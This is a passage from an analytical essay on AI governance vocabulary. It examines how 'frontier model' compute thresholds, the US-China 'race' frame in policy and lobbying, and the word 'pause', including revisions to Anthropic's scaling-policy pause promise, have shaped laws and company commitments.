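Anderljung and colleagues had suggested using compute because some safety duties begin before there is a finished model to test. A developer picks the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute a training run will take. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that legal frameworks rely on compute mainly because it makes models easy to identify early, "albeit imperfectly".

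Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold affects few companies, which is politically useful. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, recommended the bill because it focused on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The best-known defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommends compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They don't think it should determine what precautions a developer must take. The Institute for Law & AI took a similar position in comments to a California working group, calling compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement.

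The EU's threshold works roughly like this, because a developer can rebut the presumption and the Commission can add models that fall below the line. The American state laws treat the same measurement as decisive. In California, a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model and one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ is not, regardless of how dangerous either is. I think this departs from what Heim and Koessler recommend, though only mildly while the duties are mostly publishing and reporting.

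### Three ways around the number

Compute thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and she expected current thresholds to fail to reduce risk.

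Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today could be matched in a little over three years with fewer than 10²⁶. The new model would fall outside the state laws despite being equally capable. Anthropic accepts this point in its own proposal and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

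Among the models of 2026, the problem so far seems to affect those behind the leaders. The most advanced models take around 10²⁷ operations, well above every threshold, because their developers have kept raising compute while also using better algorithms to gain ability. But Mistral Large 3, one of the seven models on Sexton's list of frontier models in May, uses only about 41 billion parameters for each token. By the formula, Mistral would have needed about 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, about 26 times as many as Meta used for its large Llama model. Mistral Large 3 is therefore almost certainly not a frontier model under California law.

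That may be the right result if Mistral's model is not especially dangerous. A model below the compute threshold would be more worrying if it had the cyber abilities that led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict their models this spring. A benchmark like the one in the June executive order could identify such a model, at least for cyber risk, but the state laws would not cover it.

Distillation is a faster way to stay below a compute threshold. A company could have the large Llama model write a trillion tokens of text, then train a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Writing the text would take about 8 × 10²³ operations and training the small model about 5 × 10²². Even if a regulator counted both, the total would be less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. The small model would not match the large one, but it could reproduce much of the large model's behaviour in the areas the text covered.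 New York's original clause covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the large Llama model was trained with too little compute to count as one. None of the three state laws now has a similar clause.

The last objection concerns compute that a developer uses after training. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and much of their cost comes from answering queries, as the Center for Data Innovation points out. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a 10,000-token answer from a model the size of the large Llama takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ operations. A billion such answers would take about a fifth as much compute as training did, and none of it counts towards the threshold. The objection is only partly right about current law, because developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, which California, Illinois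 and the FRONTIER Act all count. The laws do not account for the extra ability that a user gets by letting a finished model work for longer.

Thresholds can also cover too many models. Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶, but Sexton cites a projection of 239 by 2030. The money tests greatly weaken this objection. In Illinois, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish little beyond contact details and a new model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours.

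A compute threshold will go out of date in one direction or the other, so it matters who can change it. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 federal bill that would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but only Congress could approve it. Under another bill, the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have to take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account but could only raise the thresholds. More efficient algorithms are the main reason to lower a threshold, and the regulator would have no power to do that.

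### The legal effect of a definition

New York's March 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act changed some developers' legal duties by changing definitions, without any change in the safety of their models. A startup that spent $300 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $50 million a year would have been a large developer with the full set of duties under the original act. Under the amended act, it would be an ordinary frontier developer with fewer duties. The amendments would also remove all duties under the act from a company with $2 billion in revenue that spent $110 million distilling small models from a rival's frontier model, at $10 million each, which the original act would have covered.

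Someone who knows the two definitions and the facts about a company can work out this kind of effect without a survey or a theory of framing. The choice of definition can also affect other laws. Hashim reports that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would leave child safety laws alone but override state laws that seek to govern "frontier AI". If Congress passed either, the scope of "frontier AI" would help decide which laws states could keep.

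A company whose model is well over the compute threshold can still be unsure what it has to report. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

Political and commercial interests probably shaped much of the wording of these definitions. New York changed its wording to match a law that large developers already had to follow, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the change could ease their compliance problems. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The 10²⁶ figure is harder to explain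 by interests. It began as a stopgap in a since-revoked order and has survived in three state laws and a federal bill, even though the leading models now exceed it tenfold. Copying an existing number is easier than defending a new one, and it spares companies from complying with several.

The word "frontier" has very little effect on which companies a law covers. If California replaced "frontier model" with "large model" throughout SB 53 and left the definition alone, the same companies would have to comply. SB 1047 and the Biden order used compute thresholds without calling the covered models "frontier", and the June 2026 order uses the word without a compute threshold.

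A weaker claim is that years of talk about frontier models have made large models seem the natural thing to worry about, so officials give less thought to small models, the software around models, and the companies that build them. The statutes can't settle whether this is true, but at least one alternative was available. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues that frontier rules should apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as high annual spending on AI research, and should focus on those companies' conduct.

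SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act all define "frontier model", but they reserve their heaviest duties for companies above a certain size. Drafters would have been less likely to add these size tests if the term had led them to think only about the model. The term may still have influenced where they started, since under all four a company of any size has no duties until it begins training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

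## "Race" in government plans and company lobbying

No law defines "race", so the word can change policy only by persuading someone. Its influence is therefore harder to establish than that of a statutory term like "frontier model". But officials and companies have called AI development a race for about ten years, and they have left a good record of what they wanted when they did.

### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

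In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans in technology and defence noticed at once. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS used a sponsored article in The Atlantic to describe a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The Transformer article's author co-wrote the research paper on which much of the article is based, so the two are not independent evidence.

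The language is a little older than the Chinese plan. In autumn 2016, Senator Ted Cruz warned against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

Companies soon began using the idea of a race in their lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), his prepared notes also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

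The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

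This order of events fits the view that race language steers policy, but some of the same people were involved at both stages. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the controls to a handful of officials, among them Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. They may have favoured the controls regardless of the race language. Several of them had also overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Other researchers there had warned in a study of news coverage that the arms race narrative "obscures more than it reveals". Officials could evidently come from an institution that was sceptical of the phrase and still want the controls.

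After the release of ChatGPT, three further ideas spread among officials: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas made reaching AGI first the way to win the race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to do so (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

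### A different finish line

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks argued that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had hampered American companies regardless of whether China would hamper its own. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan proposed to remove regulatory barriers, build data centres faster, discourage state regulation and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon.

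At about the same time, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes. The administration later allowed sales of the H200 under certain conditions. Trump's officials loosened the chip restrictions while saying they meant to win the race, which was also why Biden's officials had imposed them.

The two governments had different ideas of winning. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military victory from economic victory. A government that expects to fight a war with AI weapons has good reason to keep its best chips and models away from its rival, and to worry about smuggling through third countries. Economic victory is more like securing oil, and seeking it can be a reason to sell chips and models. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American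 technology stack", and he preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips rather than have China build its own.

Companies also backed each idea of winning. Nvidia, which earns money by selling chips, called the export controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which sells access to models and would have to compete with Chinese developers, called for tighter controls. Both positions could be sincere, but each also fits the company's commercial interests.

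By 2026 members of Congress were bringing up the AI race when discussing many kinds of policy. Representative Brett Guthrie mentioned it in January while his committee considered a bill to let the president waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. That month another Republican, Blake Moore, complained that the phrase had become commonplace and asked, "what strategies do we have?"

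| Who spoke of a race | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | More Pentagon spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Biden administration, from 2022 | Less Chinese access to advanced chips |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data centre construction, looser copyright rules and relief from state laws |
| Trump administration, 2025 | Less regulation and more exports of American technology |
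| Representative Andy Barr, Republican, 2026 | More coal power for data centres |
| Representative Gregory Meeks, Democrat, 2026 | A ban or limits on selling the most advanced chips to China |

Trump's use of the word "race" has been steadier than his policy. In June 2026 he signed the order inviting developers to share unreleased models with the government. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated this as a sharp change of direction. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

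### Racing for safety

Some people also use the race metaphor to argue for caution. Anthropic has long said that it wants to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be the safest. In theory, when one company adopts a visible safety practice, customers, employees and regulators will ask its rivals why they have not done the same. The safety frameworks that the big developers promised at Seoul are a possible example, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs after Anthropic did. Pressure from governments before the Bletchley and Seoul summits could also explain this order.

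A race to the top does not need a winner, because everyone benefits if a rival catches up on safety, including the company that was ahead. The Action Plan uses the same metaphor for a different kind of contest.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also made a safety argument for the national race. He wrote in 2024 that America should compete fiercely because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of that lead for time to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the leader will want to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

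Amodei has used the rivalry to argue both against and for slowing AI development. In 2023 he told Congress that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", and three years later he was asking the industry to slow down. He may have changed his mind because the models became more dangerous, but his earlier use of the race frame did not stop him from doing so.

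### How common the race frame is

The largest count of race language in the news comes from CSET's *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021). The study searched 7.9 million English-language articles from 325 American news sources, published between 2012 and 2020. It found 125,567 that mentioned AI and checked these for four frames: "Competition" (any description of AI as a contest), "Killer Robots" (autonomous weapons), "World Without Work" (lost jobs) and "Economic Gold Rush" (new wealth). A computer counted an article under Competition if a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

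| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common of the four, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three together. But more than 95 percent of the articles contained none of the four, and many of those were plain financial reporting. A reader of American news in those years would have seen far more articles about AI companies' earnings than about an AI race.

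The figure for Competition is also broader than "arms race", because it includes rivalry between companies. PR Newswire, which distributes corporate press releases, accounts for 380 of the 1,702 occurrences, and two similar services add another 129, bringing the total to about 30 percent. Many of these were presumably businesses describing their own markets. But the count could also understate geopolitical talk, because the 20-character rule would miss a speech that mentioned AI in one sentence and a race with China in the next.

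The race frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. An earlier CSET study of more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs found the same peak. Most articles that used the frame did so to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for a change or criticised the frame itself. The Americans who most often used it to argue for a change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. That fits the interests view quite well, because these people sell, fund or buy AI.

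In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("the dangerous image of the AI arms race"), Schmid, Diehl and Reuter compared 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. They looked at what each government thought it could gain, whom it expected to work with, what motivated it, and what it understood AI to be.

Schmid and colleagues found that these governments' papers only partly fit the idea of an arms race, in which AI is mainly a weapon and one country's gain is another's loss. All three governments sometimes described AI in terms of such rivalry and sometimes in terms of shared gains, though the American papers put more weight on relative advantage and the European ones on cooperation. All three also combined security with economic goals and national status. The papers occasionally discussed weapons, such as the "killer bees" mentioned in a Chinese document, but more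 often presented AI as a key technology for the whole economy. Schmid and colleagues therefore prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race" and advise policymakers to stop saying "arms race". According to PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a summary by their research group in Darmstadt, the papers leave room for cross-border cooperation that governments rarely use.

The papers Schmid and colleagues cite date from 2017 to 2021, before the chip controls and the Action Plan, so the balance may have shifted since. They believe that nationalist race talk helps create the rivalry it describes, but a comparison of documents cannot test this. The comparison does show that a government can speak of a race and of cooperation in the same strategy.

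Smaller studies suggest that industry uses the race frame more consistently than its critics use any single frame. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words by politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and members of the public in the EU, the UK and the US. Industry speakers repeatedly described AI as a journey and a race, with the same implications each time, while advocates and academics switched between many images. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, similarly found that industry witnesses often invoked competition and hostility between countries.

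### The race in lobbying

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's reading, invoked it in every policy proposal. The company warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It asked for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright restrictions on training data. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws could undermine America's lead, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

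OpenAI would have wanted most of this even without competition from China. Copyright holders were already suing it over training data, and any company would rather deal with the federal government than with fifty states. So the reply is good evidence of what OpenAI thought would persuade the Trump administration, but only weak evidence that the race shaped what it wanted.

Other companies answered the same request in similar language but asked for different policies. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported American "dominance" too, but it wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

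The campaign against California's SB 1047 is a rough test of how well the argument works. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The assembly passed the bill anyway. Governor Newsom then vetoed it, but his stated objection was to which models it covered and did not concern China. Lobbyists may have swayed him with the argument in private, but he still signed SB 53 a year later.

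The argument has also failed in Washington. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose the race to China without it, but Congress did not enact the ban. Companies and investors have kept paying to spread the message. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race in 2025. A political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

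### Does the word determine the policy?

People who describe AI development as a race have supported different policies. Some have wanted to restrict chip exports, and others have wanted to sell chips abroad. They have also called for overriding state laws and for building up federal testing, so knowing that a politician believes in an AI race is not enough to predict their position on export controls.

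The claim that there is an AI race supports a particular policy only with further premises. Abiri identifies three that the case for deregulation requires: that a lead gained by moving faster will last, that regulation slows companies down substantially, and that the extra speed improves national security by more than the missing safeguards harm it. He rejects all three. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The argument depends on these premises even if he is wrong to reject them. Biden's officials privately spoke of beating China while his 2023 order made developers report their safety tests, so the officials evidently did not accept all three premises.

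A more modest claim is that race language makes any policy attached to it easier to pass. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that people use the race to "unlock" other policies, such as overriding state laws or building infrastructure faster, which ought to stand on their own merits. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. The SB 1047 vote and the failed ban on state laws show that Sacks's claim is an exaggeration. Still, experienced lobbyists keep spending money on the message, so it probably has some effect.

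The race frame may also do more to exclude policies than to select them. Almost everyone in the table above wanted America to go faster or China to go slower, and nobody in it wanted both countries to slow down together. When Amodei proposed a slowdown, Trump dismissed it by citing the race. But Altman, who had been using race language since 2017, supported it. Trump seems to have used the frame as a convenient reason to refuse, and it doesn't seem to have prevented anyone else from agreeing.

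### The case against the frame

In an early academic criticism, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race talk from the risks of an actual race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further, calling the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction" because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. He also co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for much of what they say about China. Because these publications partly repeat one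 researcher's argument, their number is weak evidence for it.

The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It mainly aims to get factories, hospitals and other users to adopt AI, to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit the country to a particular approach. Beijing has not tried to centralise computing power, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

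Critics also argue that calling AI development a race could make it one. American officials announce a race and restrict exports. Chinese officials conclude that the United States intends to use AI to dominate them, so they put more money into catching up and treat safety agreements as a trap. American officials then cite this response as proof that they were right. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, presents this as the metaphor's main danger, more important than whether the metaphor is accurate. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, adds in his essay that domestic pressures can lock states into such competitions as firmly as any real strategic need.

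Some evidence supports parts of this loop. The Action Plan came out shortly before the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, who was there, recalls a Chinese participant saying that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, though this is one remark at one meeting. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a snowball effect, but that effect comes from the controls rather than the word "race". China would have had reason to build its own chips after October 2022 even if no American had used the word.

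The two charges are also in tension. Ó hÉigeartaigh and others argue that China is not racing to AGI, yet Americans have been saying since 2017 that it is. If talk alone were enough to start a race, it should have had more effect by now. The critics can answer that the process is slow, and that the new sentence in the five-year plan is an early sign of it. But Chinese planners might equally have added that sentence because the technology had improved.

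### The reply that the rivalry is real

Some critics of the "race" frame accept that there is a contest. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2018 that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's stated ambition to lead. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, conclude that an AI competition is clearly visible, though it is not a classic arms race. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project, considers competition between nations inevitable and objects only to calling it an arms race.

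Chinese leaders use competitive language too. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips and foundational software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the People's Daily that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Abiri thinks China has its own version of the argument for deregulation. In 2023 China dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI services, although it kept security assessments and strict content rules. Americans therefore did not invent the rivalry, but they may have misread what China is competing for, because Xi's speeches and the AI+ Initiative are mostly about industry and self-reliance.

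One view is that people say "race" because there is one, and that the word itself has little or no influence on policy. This explains why people used the language more after DeepSeek's success, but not why people who agree that there is a rivalry describe it so differently, or why the race frame took up its largest share of AI coverage in 2015.

"Race" also implies more than "rivalry" does, because a race ends and whoever is ahead at that point wins. Two countries could compete in AI for decades, as they do in cars or medicine, without either winning. Whether AI competition is a race depends on whether a lead could become permanent, for instance because AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Rendall and colleagues take that possibility seriously and think its early stages may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents. They still oppose racing, because the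 winning country might be unable to control what it had built.

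## "Pause" and "moratorium"

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI labs to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, it said, governments should "institute a moratorium". The letter thus used "pause" for a voluntary halt by companies and "moratorium" for one that governments would impose.

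The request was narrower than the word "pause" might suggest. The letter said it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and labs could have kept selling and improving the systems they had. During the six months, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. But it did not explain how to tell whether a planned model would be more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published how much compute it used for GPT-4, so other labs could not have used compute as the test.

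More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no major lab paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next flagship model, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July. No government imposed a moratorium. The letter's less famous requests, for government tracking of powerful systems and large pools of compute, had more success. Before the end of the year, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs.

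Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, believe that this kind of language was already influencing policy. They cite a September 2023 speech in which the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI", and California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, helped to draft. But neither example shows officials adopting the proposal for a pause. Von der Leyen was repeating a statement by the Center for AI Safety that did not call for one, and SB 1047 would have regulated training without halting it.

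### Four things called a pause

People have since used "pause" for at least four different things:

| Meaning | Example | What stops | When it can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| General halt | The March 2023 letter | All training above GPT-4's level | After at least six months, spent writing safety protocols |
| Company promise | Anthropic's 2023 safety policy | One company's training or releases, if its safeguards fall behind | When the safeguards are ready |
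| Conditional ban | The October 2025 statement | Anyone's development of superintelligence | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Delayed release | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 | The release of one model | When the developer is satisfied, or has a better model |

The conditional ban is the most ambitious of these. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute collected signatures for a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The statement, given in full in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

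Supporters disagreed on what to call the prohibition. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that it was "not a call for a temporary pause, as we saw in 2023", and described it as a global ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it a "Superintelligence Moratorium". Either name is defensible, because the statement sets no end date, like a ban, but does set conditions for ending, like a moratorium. Since it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, the prohibition could last a year or indefinitely.

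The institute has counted about 134,000 signatures for this statement, more than four times as many as for the 2023 letter. The difference is poor evidence that "prohibition" attracts more people than "pause", because AI advanced for two and a half years in between and different famous people signed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known company promise to pause is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The first version took effect in September 2023, three days before the letter's six months would have run out. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs, and each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic promised to stop scaling, delay releases, or both if it became able to build models that needed safeguards it didn't yet have.

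The policy included a procedure meant to ensure that a pause would come in time. Anthropic would test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra compute, grew fourfold. The company aimed to set its warning tests to trigger with a sixfold margin before the model became dangerous, so a model just below the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test and still be short of the danger point. If a test triggered before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would pause training while staff analysed the risk, and would continue the pause if they confirmed it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

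Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which it wrote in response to the British government, described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The wording then changed considerably:

| Version | Exact wording | Main way out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe |
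| 2.0, October 2024 | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | A rival about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | The same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | The promise applies only in two situations |
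| 3.4, July 2026 | "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | Anthropic's own judgement |

The promise had weakened well before 2026, although the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sounds as firm as the first version. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic would pause training only if it lacked the required security against theft of the model, not if it lacked safeguards against misuse by customers. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without similar ones, although it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

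Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the general promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the stricter safeguards in the second group. Its introduction says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world might become less safe.

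In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to "delay" in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, and its duty to delay ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that their models are safe, and Anthropic must match them. The important change was in when Anthropic had to stop, because stopping a training run for three months is the same act whether a company calls it a pause or a delay.

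### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Federal politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. One company probably couldn't build some of the later safeguards alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called its highest level of security "currently not possible". In a statement that Firstpost quoted, the company also blamed "heightened competition".

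This history mostly supports the view that interests and events drive policy. Anthropic kept the promise while it could meet the requirements at what it called reasonable cost, and rewrote it before the more expensive levels applied. But the text of the promise also seems to have changed what the company did. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's account of its own conduct, but it is plausible because staff had to meet a written requirement before a launch.

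In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund say they were at first rather negative about the new version. They argue that a pause by Anthropic would have given outsiders a credible sign of danger, whereas a report admitting to an unacceptable risk would not cause the same alarm if the company released the model anyway. They became more positive on closer study, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They prefer an honest policy to a promise to pause that the company would not keep, and they value the regular risk reports the new version introduced. They also say that Anthropic let people believe the promise was more binding than it was.

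Others were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objected in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current chatbots. She thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety".

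Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat. But all these companies faced the same competition and might have retreated without Anthropic's example.

In November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety joined scientists, legal scholars and technology executives in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using safety as a brand while racing to build AI that can improve itself, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained, but it fits the earlier footnote quite well. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) called the signatories a rare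 coalition. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute behind the 2023 letter, signed the statement. So did Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, as *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) noted. The statement doesn't ask anyone to pause, and Verdon would have been unlikely to sign it if it had.

Anthropic had meanwhile restored the word "pause". In April, Anthropic (2026) added a clarification that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which it said had always been true. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company would strongly consider pausing, though neither statement obliges it to do so.

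### A moratorium on regulation

In spring 2025, "moratorium" took on nearly the opposite meaning in Washington. House Republicans added a clause to that year's main tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. This moratorium would have applied to state regulators, while companies could have kept training models of any size.

The 2023 letter probably had little influence on this use of the word. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year moratorium on taxing internet access, which it kept renewing and made permanent in 2016. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" for AI regulation in 2024. For supporters, the word suggested a familiar way to protect a young industry, though opponents could reply that the internet moratorium had become permanent.

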